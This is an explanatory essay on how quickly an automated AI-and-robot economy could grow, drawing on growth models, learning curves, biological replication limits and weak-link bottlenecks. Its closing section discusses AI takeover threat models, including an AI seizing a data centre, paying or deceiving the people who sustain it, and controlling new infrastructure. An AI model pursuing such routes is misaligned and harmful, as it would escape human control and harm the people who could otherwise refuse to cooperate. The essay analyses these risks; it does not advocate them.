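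A machine economy would not necessarily slow down too. American engineers saved labour because labour was expensive, and engineers who were short of machinery would try to save machinery. But we can't tell from the learning curves how fast they would succeed, because few industries have had both cheap labour and a strong reason to economise on capital. I. J. Good's machine that designs better machines would have to design ones that save machinery.

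### Gains without new inventions

The third part of Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* arrived at its doubling time of four to eight months by combining several ways to save capital with existing methods. The evidence for some of these savings is much better than for others.

The safest adjustment is to remove whatever serves only human workers. Most of the saving comes from office and commercial buildings, whether owned or rented. Smaller savings come from things like the lunches a mining company buys for its staff, which appear in the tables as an input to ore.

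Better management would raise output by less than the gap between plants suggests. In a typical manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile produces about 50 per cent more from the same inputs as the average plant. Binder attributes only about a third of the differences between plants to things AI could supply, such as management, research and workers' education. The rest comes from location, pricing and errors in the data. Closing that third of the gap would raise the average plant's output by roughly 12 per cent, and Binder assumes that half of this gain is saved labour, which would already be cheap. Forethought, by contrast, allowed a factor of three for better-run firms.

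Equipment that wears out sooner could help more. For example, one machine might cost $100,000 and last 30 years, while another that does the same job costs $80,000 and lasts 10. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, the first costs about $8,300 a year in interest and wear, and the second costs $12,000. At 80 per cent, a plausible rate for an economy that can nearly double in a year, the first costs about $83,300 and the second $72,000, so the shorter-lived machine becomes the better buy.

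It is uncertain how much cheaper engineers could make each kind of equipment. Foundations have to bear a given load and power lines have to carry a given current, so neither can get much lighter. Binder's upper estimates came from Anthropic's AI model Claude, which listed the main components of each kind of equipment and judged how much they could shrink. No measurements support these figures, and Binder considers them aggressive.

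The last change is to use more labour and less machinery. Binder estimates that robots and computing could replace a worker for about 8 per cent of the current wage. In one version of the model, half of all industries respond by cutting their machinery per unit of output by more than half. But economists measured how readily companies replace machinery with labour when wages changed by small amounts, and nobody has observed a 92 per cent fall.

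Binder's other way to estimate this gain was to bring back production methods from the older tables. The most reliable comparisons between old and modern products use physical units, such as tonnes of metal or kilowatt-hours of electricity. The results below all assume that plants run day and night and that builders match the fastest construction times on record:

| Changes to production | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
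|---|---|---|
| No capital or services for human workers | 0.88 | 9 months |
| The same, plus old methods for goods compared in physical units | 1.12 | 7 months |
| No old methods, but better management, cheaper equipment and more labour | 1.28 to 1.41 | 6 months |
| Old methods for all 97 comparable goods, better management and cheaper equipment | 1.69 to 1.84 | 4.5 to 5 months |

I think the second row is the strongest reason to expect a doubling time well under a year, because it doesn't depend on Claude's estimates or on an extreme extrapolation about wages.

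These gains happen only once. While companies were replacing their old plants, each doubling would take less time than the last, and for a few years the economy would appear to be accelerating. Once they had finished, growth would settle at a new constant rate, and accelerating further would require inventions.

### Software, chips and factories together

The case for lasting acceleration is stronger when the loop includes computing, because software and chips have improved much faster than factories. Forethought estimated the chance that each AI feedback loop would accelerate once AI and robots did all the work in it, and how far it could go before reaching physical limits. The last column uses effective compute, or computing power adjusted for better software. Each order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

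| Loop | Chance of acceleration | Room to grow |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 50% | 12 orders of magnitude |
| Chip technology alone | 65% | 6 |
| Chip production alone | 80% | 5 |
| All three together | 90% | 23 |

Of the single loops, chip production has the highest estimated chance of accelerating, because copying robots and factories already puts it at the threshold and any improvement in the robots would push it above. Scarcer ore could push it back below, but Forethought notes that innovation has more than made up for scarcity in the past. A loop only slightly above the threshold would grow almost exponentially, so a high chance of acceleration is not evidence of strong acceleration.

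Estimates of how much room remains for improvement are rough. For software, Forethought supposes that training the first AI to match top human experts takes 10^29 calculations. A person learns with about 10^24, which suggests that training could become five orders of magnitude more efficient, and Forethought guesses that it could improve by another seven after matching human efficiency. Chips could improve by about two orders of magnitude with the current approach and about six if they came close to Landauer's limit, the least energy that ordinary computing can use. Chip production could grow by five orders of magnitude using energy captured on Earth, and by another nine if people captured all the sun's output from space.

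Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, and at that pace, growth of 23 orders of magnitude would take 23 years. Forethought thinks the fastest conceivable pace is a doubling every day or so, though it doesn't predict growth that fast. At that pace, the same growth would take about eleven weeks.

Instead, it describes three paths as fairly plausible. On the gradual path, software and chip design can't accelerate by themselves, so progress starts at about the pace of the early 2020s and speeds up as robots build more chip factories. On the bumpy path, software improves rapidly by about three orders of magnitude, then stalls until chip production catches up. On the rapid path, software improves by six or more orders of magnitude, and the resulting AI shortens the delays in making chips before progress noticeably slows.

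All these figures describe computing, and a large increase in computing would not by itself let anyone build another steelworks any faster. But it would greatly increase the amount of research on steelworks. Binder expects AI minds to vastly outnumber human ones within a few doublings, at which point the assumption of fixed technology would no longer hold.

More researchers may not produce proportionally faster progress. In Epoch AI's *Economics of AI*, the economist Phil Trammell gives the example of engineers and management scientists trying to speed up an assembly line. The more of them there are, the faster they improve it, but even an infinite number could achieve only so much in five minutes, because they have to change something and see what happens. How soon AI could double the speed of heavy industry therefore depends partly on how much it can learn without running the machines.

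### What flies and rats show

Since learning curves can't give a maximum speed, Forethought looked for one in biology. At 29°C, a fruit fly takes seven days to grow from egg to adult, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day. Two flies could therefore become about 200 in eight days, doubling roughly every 29 hours. Rats, in good conditions, double in about six weeks. Bacteria double faster, but Forethought excludes them because they are too simple to direct the construction of complicated machines. It settles on days or weeks as an upper limit on how fast robots could double.

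Animals such as fruit flies show that physics allows small bodies with brains to reproduce quickly. They are poor evidence about an industrial economy because they have very low closure, meaning they make few of their own inputs. Plants and yeast have already captured the energy and assembled the sugars and proteins that a fruit fly eats, so the fly is more like a factory that receives nearly finished parts. It also produces only flies, while an automated economy has to make turbines, chips, ships and every machine involved in making those.

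Forethought suggests that fast replicators could multiply first and then switch to building larger machines, either by instinct or on instructions from AI. It concedes that we can't give a fruit fly arbitrary instructions. A fly's brain also can't run general software as a chip can, so how fast flies grow brains may not indicate how fast machines could produce computers.

Plants are a better comparison because they capture their own energy. A reader of Forethought's study pointed to duckweed, a small floating plant, as evidence that a solar energy system could recover the energy used to build it in a day or two instead of a year. Some algae double in a couple of hours, but *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* objects that algae can't generate electricity, support a large structure or send energy over long distances, so nothing like them could power an economy.

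### Size and speed

Biology does suggest that smaller things copy themselves faster. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, plotted replication time against mass for 126 species and 9 real or proposed machines. The trend was

replication time in seconds = 17.8 million × (mass in kilograms)^(1/4).

Something 10,000 times lighter therefore copies itself ten times faster. The formula gives a copying time of about an hour for a bacterium, six or seven days for a one-milligram insect and seven months for a one-kilogram animal.

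The formula fits machines only loosely. It predicts that NASA's 100-ton lunar factory would take ten years to replicate, but the designers' target was one year. Several of the machines exist only as proposals, so their replication times are what their designers hoped for and have not been measured. A robot built from Lego did copy itself, far faster than the formula predicts, but its design was comparatively simple. Freitas and Merkle note that replication time also depends on how much a machine must make from raw material, and say that nobody has established whether the biological law applies to machines.

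The formula clearly doesn't apply to a whole economy. By that formula, an object weighing 800 million tonnes, as much as all the copper ever mined, would take more than 500 years to copy itself. The world's machines and buildings weigh far more than that, yet the economy doubles in about 23 years. An economy grows like a population, with many plants building new ones at the same time, so the size that matters is that of the smallest set of machines that can reproduce together. As the NASA team found, nobody knows how small that set could be.

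Small machines should also work faster, because a cutting tool moving at the same speed finishes in half the time if it has half as far to go. The engineer Carl Feynman uses this in *It's Time for a Self-Reproducing Machine* (2024), which describes a metal box one metre on each side, full of small machine tools and robot arms. The box is a standard machine shop shrunk to a fifth of its size in each dimension, which reduces its weight from 6,250 kilograms to 50. It would build a copy of itself in about a month from 60 kilograms of steel castings, electronics and other parts.

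Commenters mostly objected that the box would still depend on outside inputs. It could not make its own chips or camera sensors, and one engineer thought Feynman had underestimated how much more effort those parts take than working steel. Another commenter's former employer had spent more than a decade trying to automate machining. Its machines often ran for six hours or more without help, but they still needed people. Feynman expects the project to take many years. Even if it worked, the one-month doubling time would cover only the workshop, and its suppliers would have to double too.

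### Molecular manufacturing

The physicist Richard Feynman proposed taking miniaturisation much further. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* recounts his scheme, in which an operator uses a remote-controlled machine shop to build a working copy a quarter of the size, then uses that copy to build another a quarter of the copy's size, and so on. Twelve steps would shrink a one-metre machine to less than a ten-thousandth of a millimetre. At about that scale, machines might build objects by placing molecules in chosen positions, which is called molecular manufacturing. Forethought expects this to be the last stage of an industrial explosion, once larger machines can't get any faster.

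Freitas and Merkle suggest that such machines could copy themselves in about 1,000 seconds, compared with months or years for metre-sized ones. A millionfold expansion takes 20 doublings, or about five and a half hours at that speed. (They give two and a half days, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) The same expansion would take metre-sized machines 2 to 20 years, and they think few investors would wait that long for a factory that might be nearly obsolete by the time it was large enough to use.

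Nobody has built a general-purpose molecular factory. The 1,000-second figure is also for one machine with everything it needs at hand, and an economy of such machines would still have to collect energy.

Binder's work on energy gives a more useful limit because it doesn't depend on how intelligent the machines are. Chemistry sets a minimum amount of energy needed to make each kilogram of a material. The best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice that minimum, and decades of effort have barely changed the ratio. Binder's lightweight solar system takes about ten days to generate the energy used to make it, and would still take about three if every material were made with the minimum energy.

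*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* finds that the fastest doubling time for such energy systems stays between about ten days and a month, even after counting the factories and allowing up to twelve days of delay at each link in the supply chain. Much of the gain comes from the panels rather than from better factories, since the system could still double in about 32 days if the factories that make it needed as much capital as today's do.

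Even with molecular machines, batteries and power lines would still take energy and materials to build. A battery stores energy in chemical bonds, and building it takes energy to form similar bonds, so a good battery takes a lot of energy to build however small the tools are. Power lines need a certain amount of metal to carry a given current. Binder therefore expects a doubling time of weeks, like that of the solar power system above, for a molecular economy that stores power overnight and sends it across a country. One that did everything locally, in daylight, might double its energy supply in several days.

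The rest of the economy might not grow as fast as energy production. Binder thinks mining and smelting could probably come close, but is less sure about vehicles, robots and chips, which depend on long supply chains and complicated manufacturing. Their minimum doubling times are much harder to work out from physics. So the minimum of weeks applies to the part of the economy where doubling times are easiest to calculate, and chip plants could be slower by an unknown amount.

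## How tasks that still need people limit growth

The growth rates in the last four sections assume that machines can do every job involved in making more machines. Many economists doubt this. They expect some essential tasks to still need people and to hold back output however plentiful everything else becomes. The Stanford economist Charles Jones points out in *AI and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but its users are not 100 million times as productive.

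### Weak links and cost disease

Economists usually describe this problem with a constant-elasticity production function. For two kinds of work, it is

*Y* = [(1 − *w*) × *M*^((ε − 1)/ε) + *w* × *H*^((ε − 1)/ε)]^(ε/(ε − 1)).

*Y* is output, *M* is the work machines do and *H* is the work people do, all relative to their starting levels, so each begins at 1. The weight *w* is the importance of the human tasks. The elasticity of substitution, ε, measures how easily more of one kind of work makes up for a shortage of the other. If ε is zero, extra machine work adds nothing unless people do more work too. If ε is 1, the function becomes the standard formula from the first section, in which more machines always increase output. If ε is below 1, the amount of work people do limits how high output can go, however much work machines do.

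With ε at 0.5, the function simplifies to

*Y* = 1 / ((1 − *w*)/*M* + *w*/*H*).

Suppose the human tasks have a weight of 0.05 and the amount of human work never changes. Ten times as much machine work then raises output by a factor of 6.9, a hundred times as much by 16.8 and a thousand times as much by 19.6. However many machines the economy adds, output can't exceed 1/0.05, or 20 times its starting level.

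As machine work becomes abundant, its price falls, so a growing share of spending goes to the people doing the rest. In this example, the share of income going to human tasks rises from 5 per cent to 84 per cent when machine work increases a hundredfold. Economists call this cost disease, after a 1967 paper by William Baumol. Farming is the classic case, since its productivity has risen enormously while its share of the economy has shrunk towards zero.

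A ceiling of 20 times the starting level still allows a lot of growth, since an economy growing at 3 per cent a year would take about a century to reach it. If machine work doubled every year, output would grow by 90 per cent in the first year, 37 per cent in the fifth and 13 per cent in the seventh. But the ceiling is very sensitive to ε, and if ε is 0.3, the ceiling is only 3.6 times the starting level.

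Aghion, Jones and Jones show in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that cost disease can keep growth steady even as machines take over almost all tasks. In their example, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, and output grows at a constant rate. The human share of tasks falls towards zero, but people still earn about two-thirds of all income because their few remaining tasks are essential and expensive. This result depends on the assumed pace of automation, and the economists say nobody knows enough to predict whether the real pace would be faster or slower. If machines eventually did every task, including research, growth could still explode.

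### Evidence from past automation

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, tried to measure how much automation has contributed to growth in the United States. No official statistics record which tasks machines have taken over and when, so they asked an AI system, OpenAI's Deep Research. For each sector, it listed a hundred or more essential tasks that people could in principle do, such as assembling engines, and estimated how much of each task machines did at points about ten years apart. For private business as a whole, the average share done by machines rose from about a third in 1950 to 81 per cent in 2023.

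Jones and Tonetti combined these estimates with official data on output, labour and capital. They found that machines had improved at their tasks much faster than people had at theirs, by at least 3.6 percentage points a year in private business. In their model, automating a task brings no immediate gain, because a firm switches to a machine when the machine costs the same as the worker. The gain comes afterwards, as the machine improves.

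They then asked what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken on a new task. Total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain, would have lost at least 87 per cent of its growth from 1950 to 2023. The automated tasks would have become so cheap that improving them further hardly mattered.

Jones and Tonetti assumed an ε of 0.3 to calculate the 87 per cent, so it is not an independent test of the weak-link theory. With an ε of 0.1, the loss is 57 per cent. The 87 per cent also depends heavily on the AI system's estimates. If automation went half as fast as estimated, the machines' advantage shrinks from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, and Jones and Tonetti give no figure for the lost growth in that case. Both sides of the argument can use the finding. If most past growth came from giving machines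 new tasks, an AI that took on new tasks much faster should raise growth.

The evidence for a low ε is somewhat better. A review of many studies put the elasticity between capital and labour at about 0.3, though other estimates are as high as 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower than the one between capital and labour, which also reflects firms' ability to automate more tasks when wages rise. Spending on computers is also consistent with a low ε. The share of business income that pays for computing equipment fell from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent recently, even though the amount of computing grew enormously. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have risen.

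### Forecasts with weak links

In one of two versions of their model, Jones and Tonetti assume that AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950, with machines taking over about 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year. Growth in income per person then rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075. For 75 years, it makes no visible difference whether machines will eventually do every task or 3 per cent will always need people.

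In the second version, the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where machines took over about 4 per cent of the remaining tasks each year. Growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

As with AI research, the outcome depends on whether a measure of feedback exceeds 1. It is 0.95 in the first version and 2.06 in the second. Even at 0.95, growth would settle at 19 per cent a year, but only after a very long transition.

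Both versions base their rate of automation on history. Automating half of the remaining tasks takes 41 years at 1.7 per cent a year and 17 years at 4 per cent. Binder and Forethought consider an economy in which AI and robots become able to do nearly every job within a decade or so. Neither version models that case, so the simulations are better evidence about gradual automation than about what would follow AGI.

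In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2015) looked in American data for early signs of explosive growth. In his model, growth accelerates without limit if the elasticity of substitution between labour and "information capital", such as computers and software, is above 1. With an elasticity of 1.25 and computers improving by 10 per cent a year, growth becomes extremely fast after about 70 years.

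Five of Nordhaus's seven tests were negative. Neither productivity growth nor wage growth was rising, for example. The two positive tests showed that capital's share of income was rising, as was information capital's share of all capital. Nordhaus extrapolated the first trend and found that capital's share of income would reach 80 per cent around 2100, roughly when growth in the model passes 20 per cent a year. The tests could show that an acceleration had begun, but they could not predict one caused by a new kind of machine. An AI that could replace workers in most jobs would raise the elasticity, and data from before its arrival would not show this.

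The best-known low forecast comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reports his estimate that AI will raise total factor productivity by at most 0.66 per cent over ten years, or less than 0.07 per cent a year. The ten-year figure falls below 0.53 per cent after allowing for hard-to-learn tasks, which depend heavily on context and have no objective measure of success for an AI to learn from. Jones and Tonetti report that the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices of data and arrived at 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times his first estimate.

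Acemoglu's 2024 estimate covers a single decade in which AI takes over a limited set of tasks. Even if it proves right, it has little bearing on an economy in which AI can do most work. The tenfold gap between the two estimates also shows how much such forecasts depend on guesses about which tasks AI will do and how much money that will save.

### Moving people to the remaining tasks

So far we have assumed that the amount of human work in the remaining tasks stays fixed, but workers who lose their jobs to machines can move to those tasks. Suppose an economy has 20 equally important tasks, with the workforce split evenly among them. Machines take over 19, and everybody moves to the last one. That task now has 20 times as many workers, so output can rise twentyfold even if no amount of machine work can replace any of theirs.

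If machine work can partly make up for human work, the gain is larger. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, give formulas for the ceiling when machine work is unlimited. Written in terms of ε, with *f* as the fraction of tasks that still need people, they are

ceiling if workers stay where they are = (1/*f*)^(ε/(1 − ε)),

ceiling if all workers move = (1/*f*)^(1/(1 − ε)).

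Moving everyone multiplies the ceiling by 1/*f*, whatever the elasticity. With one task in 20 left, the ceilings are:

| Elasticity of substitution | Workers stay where they are | All workers move to the last task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No gain | 20 times |
| 0.3 | 3.6 times | 72 times |
| 0.5 | 20 times | 400 times |
| 0.7 | About 1,100 times | About 22,000 times |

The bottom row would require an unrealistic number of machines, but the rows above it matter for the dispute. Erdil and Besiroglu take their elasticities, which range from 0.45 to 0.87, from studies of capital and labour. If Jones and Tonetti are right that the elasticity between tasks is lower, those values are too high. Even at 0.3, output could rise 72-fold if everyone moved to the tasks that still need people. Whether people can move may therefore matter more than the exact elasticity. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence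 Explosion* uses the second formula as the limit on AI research when computing power is unlimited and some research tasks still need people.

Leaving displaced workers idle can make automation look much less valuable. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if cognitive work now accounts for a third of GDP and machines did all of it for free, output would rise by only about 19 per cent at an elasticity of 0.3 (they round it to 18). But this calculation leaves half of the workforce, measured by pay, with nothing to do. If those people took up the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, output would rise by 48 per cent under the same function. If the equipment for those jobs also doubled, output would rise by a factor of 2.4. Jones and Tonetti's simulations, unlike this calculation, let workers move.

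### When people can't move

The argument fails if only a few people can do the last task. Suppose the task is a kind of surgery, and training could only double the number of people who do it. The amount of human work then doubles instead of rising twentyfold, and at an elasticity of 0.5 the ceiling falls from 400 times the starting level to 40 times.

Legal authority can be even harder to share. A country can license more doctors and appoint more judges, although training them may take years. But if the law requires one minister to approve every new power line, displaced office workers can't help with the approvals. Companies may also keep people in charge of important decisions because they don't trust AI to make them. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this could prevent explosive growth if it left a quarter of all tasks to people and the elasticity was as low as a third.

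*Some Simple Economics of AGI* identifies the main constraint as the need for people to check that the AI's work is right. Extra people would help only if they understood the work well enough to find the mistakes. If AI produced designs for chip plants faster than experts could review them, hiring former accountants would not speed up the reviews much.

Other tasks are too scattered for people to spend all their time on them. Timothy B. Lee expects an automated mine to still need a person. If that person has to be on site all day to do a few minutes of work, automation has freed hardly anyone. The company would need a way for one person to serve many mines, perhaps by operating a robot remotely.

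Extra people also can't speed up the growth of crops, or a drug trial that has to wait for the disease to run its course. Tamay Besiroglu, a co-author of the review of explosive growth, replies that researchers could run many experiments at once. Engineers could launch dozens of rocket designs together, instead of launching one, studying the explosion and trying again a year later. This would be wasteful, but a rich economy that was short of time could afford it.

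### Why growth stayed steady before

For more than a century, workers have moved to other jobs when machines took over their work, as dockworkers did when cranes arrived and human calculators did when computers arrived. Growth didn't speed up, and American income per person kept rising at about 2 per cent a year. In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate published in 2023, Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu disagree about what this implies. Clancy, an economist who studies innovation, asks why the result should be different when machines take over cognitive work.

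He explains the past with a simple version of the model by Aghion and colleagues. Suppose machines take over 1 per cent of research tasks each year, freeing 1 per cent of researchers to work on the rest. Suppose also that discoveries get harder, so each task needs 1 per cent more work every year. The two effects cancel, and growth stays at 2 per cent. For growth to explode, machines must either take over tasks much faster than before or take over all of them.

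Besiroglu agrees with that conclusion but expects one or the other to happen. Earlier machines each automated a small piece of production, and engineers had to redesign the work around them. An AI that could do anything a person can might take over many tasks at once, with much less redesign. Computing power is also easier to increase than the supply of engineers. This argument is a good reason to expect a break with the past if such an AI exists. It is less convincing for an AI that is excellent at some tasks and poor at others, because companies would have to reorganise work around the gaps, as they did with earlier machines.

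### Tasks that would hold up the machines

Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people may keep doing for decades: sitting with a confused dementia patient through the night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sport. All of this work counts towards GDP, but only rewiring and negotiation are part of building more factories.

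A task that needs people therefore limits the reproduction of machines only if the machines depend on it somewhere in their supply chain. In Binder's breakdown of the work that a fast-growing automated economy would need, about a sixth was outdoor work, maintenance and repair. If people had to do all of that, and everyone now doing the other five-sixths of the work joined them, output could grow at least sixfold before workers ran out. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the limit would be 36-fold. Even sixfold growth would be two and a half doublings, more than the economy has achieved in the past 50 years at 3 per cent a year.

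This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that office workers could become competent electricians and mechanics. It also leaves out decisions made by people outside the industrial workforce, such as whether to grant the planning permission a factory may need.

### Whether people would want so much

An economy could also stop growing because people had all they wanted. In 1930 John Maynard Keynes imagined that people might be eight times better off in a hundred years, and suggested that their problem would then be how to use their leisure. Nordhaus notes that the hundred years are nearly over and that people show no sign of having all the goods they want.

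People tire of particular goods. Nordhaus found that American consumers from 1929 to 2012 tended to spend a smaller share of their money on the products whose prices fell fastest. This is cost disease arising from how consumers spend. But the effect was small, and for a group of products with reliable data it reduced consumption growth by at most 0.1 percentage points a year.

In *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit*, an engineer who builds AI systems answers the objection. Rich people would not want ten houses each, but they might want far better hospitals and medical equipment. An MRI scanner can cost more than $1 million, largely because skilled people make small numbers of very complicated parts for it. If skilled labour were nearly free, many more people could have such things.

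People may also prefer to get some services from other people. Computers play better chess than any human, but audiences still pay to watch human champions. Erdil and Besiroglu think that 5 to 10 per cent of today's tasks might be of this kind, and that with an elasticity of 0.7 output could grow by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 or more. If the share were 25 per cent and the elasticity a third, output would grow only by a factor of 8. They think the second case is too pessimistic, but Jones and Tonetti's preferred elasticity is 0.3, slightly below a third.

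Saturation of consumer demand is a stronger objection to forecasts of GDP than to forecasts of industrial growth, because companies and governments might keep buying after most households had everything they wanted. A company might want more machines to increase its market share, and a government might want more weapons.

### Slow adoption

Clancy expects "a billion little bottlenecks" to slow the spread of AI. Some jobs leave no records for an AI to learn from, so a robot might have to learn them at the pace of a human apprentice. Other bottlenecks include licences, safety approvals and shortages of raw materials. He doesn't think any one of these would prevent explosive growth. But the products of industries without such problems would become cheap, and those industries would shrink as a share of the economy. The slower industries would then determine how fast the economy grows.

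The larger the eventual gain, the longer automation can take and still produce explosive growth, which Erdil and Besiroglu define as more than 30 per cent a year. To average that rate, an eightfold gain has to happen within 8 years, a hundredfold gain within 18 and a 10,000-fold gain within 35. They think 30 to 40 years is about the longest that the shift from noticeable economic effects to full automation could take. A hundredfold gain spread over that period would mean average growth of 12 to 17 per cent a year, which is below their threshold but four to six times the recent rate.

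Growth would be uneven, because automating the last tasks raises output the most. Suppose that machines take over 1 per cent of today's tasks every year, machine work is unlimited, workers move freely between tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (ε) is 0.5. When half the tasks still need people, automating another 1 per cent of today's tasks raises output by about 4 per cent. When only 5 per cent still need people, it raises output by 56 per cent. Weak links can therefore make growth slow at first and very fast later, but only if machines eventually take over nearly all tasks.

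High prices for the remaining tasks would also attract investment in automating them. If wiring became the main obstacle to new data centres, a robot that could wire a building would be very valuable. Clancy accepts this but replies that rising wages have always given companies a reason to automate, yet growth did not speed up. The incentive would be much larger in an economy where machines had made everything else cheap. But a large reward doesn't guarantee that anyone can automate the task, and it wouldn't change a law that requires a person to do it.

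### From possible to likely

A reader of Moorhouse's interview with Binder pointed out that showing an economy could double every year doesn't show that it will. Clancy argues more broadly that economists built their growth models to explain economies that grow by a few per cent a year, using simplifications that are harmless at that rate but might matter a great deal at ten times the rate. He also thinks the future could go many ways, and that explosive growth requires favourable answers to a series of uncertain questions.

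Besiroglu replies that world growth has accelerated before, and that several East Asian economies have grown by more than 10 per cent a year while catching up with richer ones. These precedents are only partly relevant, since the East Asian economies were adopting technology that already existed elsewhere. He also argues that the uncertain questions are linked, because if AI were very good at solving problems, it would probably help with many of the bottlenecks at once.

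Links of this kind can change the odds considerably. Suppose each of five possible obstacles has a 20 per cent chance of preventing explosive growth. If they are independent, the chance that at least one prevents it is 67 per cent. If all five depend on the same fact, such as a very low elasticity of substitution, that chance could be as low as 20 per cent.

In their debate, Clancy gave explosive growth a 10 to 20 per cent chance and Besiroglu gave it 65 per cent, both assuming that AI can do most or all human tasks. They defined explosive growth as at least ten times the past century's growth rate for at least a decade. Clancy also expected AI to raise growth, so much of their disagreement is about whether growth will be fast or extremely fast.

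### What the surveys conclude

In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) sort economic growth models by what they assume about AI. If AI only makes machines more productive at what they already do, labour soon limits output and the effect on growth is small. If AI makes machines good substitutes for people, or lets them take over more and more tasks, growth usually speeds up. They conclude that sufficiently advanced AI would probably speed up growth, but they don't estimate how likely any particular outcome is.

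Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation, scarce resources and slow automation, and judge each one unlikely or very unlikely to prevent it by itself. Taking all nine together, they put the chance of explosive growth this century at about even if AGI arrives this century, and they consider any estimate below 20 per cent unreasonably low. Their survey leaves the dispute mainly about the models' assumptions on how many tasks will need people, how easily machines can make up for them and how long automation will take.

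Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, try to explain the pace of automation instead of assuming it. In their model, AI needs data about a task before it can do the task well, and the data come from doing the work, so workers help to train their own replacements. For example, a company that records its electricians is collecting data to train a robot electrician.

Automation's need for data partly reverses the weak-link argument. If tasks are essential, the economy can't stop doing them, so data about them keep accumulating until machines can take them over, and automation is complete in the long run. If other work can easily replace them, companies may concentrate on what machines already do well and never collect enough data to automate the rest. Some tasks can then stay with people permanently, unless data from one task also help automate others.

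If the stock of capital is fixed, the last part of automation is slow, because the share of tasks that people do falls as a power of time. For example, if the share fell in proportion to 1 divided by the number of years, it would reach 10 per cent after 10 years but 1 per cent only after 100. In the model by Aghion and colleagues, by contrast, going from 10 to 1 per cent takes no longer than going from 100 to 10.

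In Farboodi and colleagues' model, growth becomes explosive when the economy can reinvest its output in more capital, even if tasks are hard to substitute and extra data bring steeply diminishing returns. Wages stagnate in the long run because machines take over the well-paid bottleneck tasks as fast as higher productivity raises the value of those tasks. The model does not predict when this would happen, and the result depends on machines continuing to improve at every task as data accumulate. A task that the law reserves for people would still need a person, however much data it produced.

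## Who could steer or stop the expansion

People who do the tasks machines can't do have some say over whether those tasks get done. If robots can build all of a data centre except the wiring, the electricians can refuse to wire it. As closure rises, the expansion depends on fewer people, so fewer people can stop it by refusing to take part.

People can refuse to cooperate, which limits both AI systems that act against people and people who use AI against others. An AI system that seized a data centre today would soon need people to provide electricity, repairs and new chips. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people currently sustain the world's AI. Similarly, a general who wants to overthrow a government needs soldiers who will obey. Capable robots could replace both the repair crews and the soldiers. Forethought points out that many routes to an AI takeover involve AI controlling new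 physical infrastructure, so a faster industrial explosion could bring a takeover sooner.

### What people can withhold

The table extends Forethought's account of who would control each of the AI feedback loops.

| What machines can do | What the expansion still needs from people | Who could refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Improve AI software | Chips, electricity, money and all physical work | Chip makers, power companies, investors, customers, governments |
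| Also design better chips | Chip plants and the machines inside them | Semiconductor companies and the countries they operate in |
| Also do most of the work in plants, power stations and mines | Land, permits and the last human tasks | Landowners, regulators, a few kinds of specialist |
| Everything | No labour at all | Whoever can enforce a law or a property right, or use force |

Workers' bargaining power would not fall steadily from one row to the next. In the weak-link example from the previous section, people doing the last human tasks earned a growing share of income. They would also gain bargaining power, since a strike by a few thousand power-line crews might hold up a large part of the expansion. But this would give companies a strong reason to automate line work, and once they succeeded, the crews could no longer delay the expansion by striking.

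Some refusals to supply take effect much faster than others. A data centre without its own generators stops as soon as the power company cuts it off, but existing chips keep running if chip makers stop selling new ones. Even if a fifth of the remaining chips failed every year, about half would still work after three years. An AI system or a government with a large stock of chips and its own power station could therefore keep operating for some time after its suppliers stopped selling to it, even with low closure.

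Refusal also requires people to know what they are helping with and to act together. An AI system could pay or deceive people, and a government could threaten them. Tens of millions of people may keep AI running, but very few could tell whether their work was supporting a takeover.

### Could one project outgrow the world?

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, debated whether one small group could pull ahead of everyone else. One of their examples was UberTool, an imaginary company that uses its own tools to make better tools and might come to dominate most industries. Their posts and those of colleagues later appeared as a book.

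Yudkowsky (2008), in *Total Nano Domination*, notes that nobody took over the world with computers, even though engineers use computers to design better ones. A company that wrote better software still had to buy chips from Intel and electricity from a utility. It couldn't improve those products itself, so its gains could compound only within its own part of the work. The more of its supply chain a project contains, the more each improvement helps with the next.

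Yudkowsky's extreme case was molecular manufacturing. A factory that could build anything from atoms, including solar cells and more factories, would hardly need the outside economy. He guessed that nobody could have taken over the world with a modern computer sent back to 1950, because the computer industry relies on chip plants. Somebody with a molecular factory and a library of designs might manage it.

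He also thought such technology would make rivalries less stable. Today, little happens when a laboratory announces a battery that is 50 per cent better, because somebody has to build a plant to make it. If a country could refit all its weapons with the new battery within minutes, the same announcement could set off a military crisis.

Hanson thought people who imagine self-sufficient projects underestimate how much everyone gains from trade. In *Dreams of Autarky* (1999), he argued that the worldwide division of labour made people rich and that they are unlikely to give it up. Small isolated groups become more capable, but groups that trade do too, and they stay far ahead. His 2008 post *Whither Manufacturing?* adds that there is no general reason to expect nanotechnology to make production local. In a later reply, *Foom Debate, Again*, he notes that dozens of factors have affected growth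 over the last few million years, but growth rates have made only three sudden, lasting jumps. He concludes that one new factor, such as AI that can redesign its own mind, is unlikely to cause another jump unless there is a special reason to expect it.

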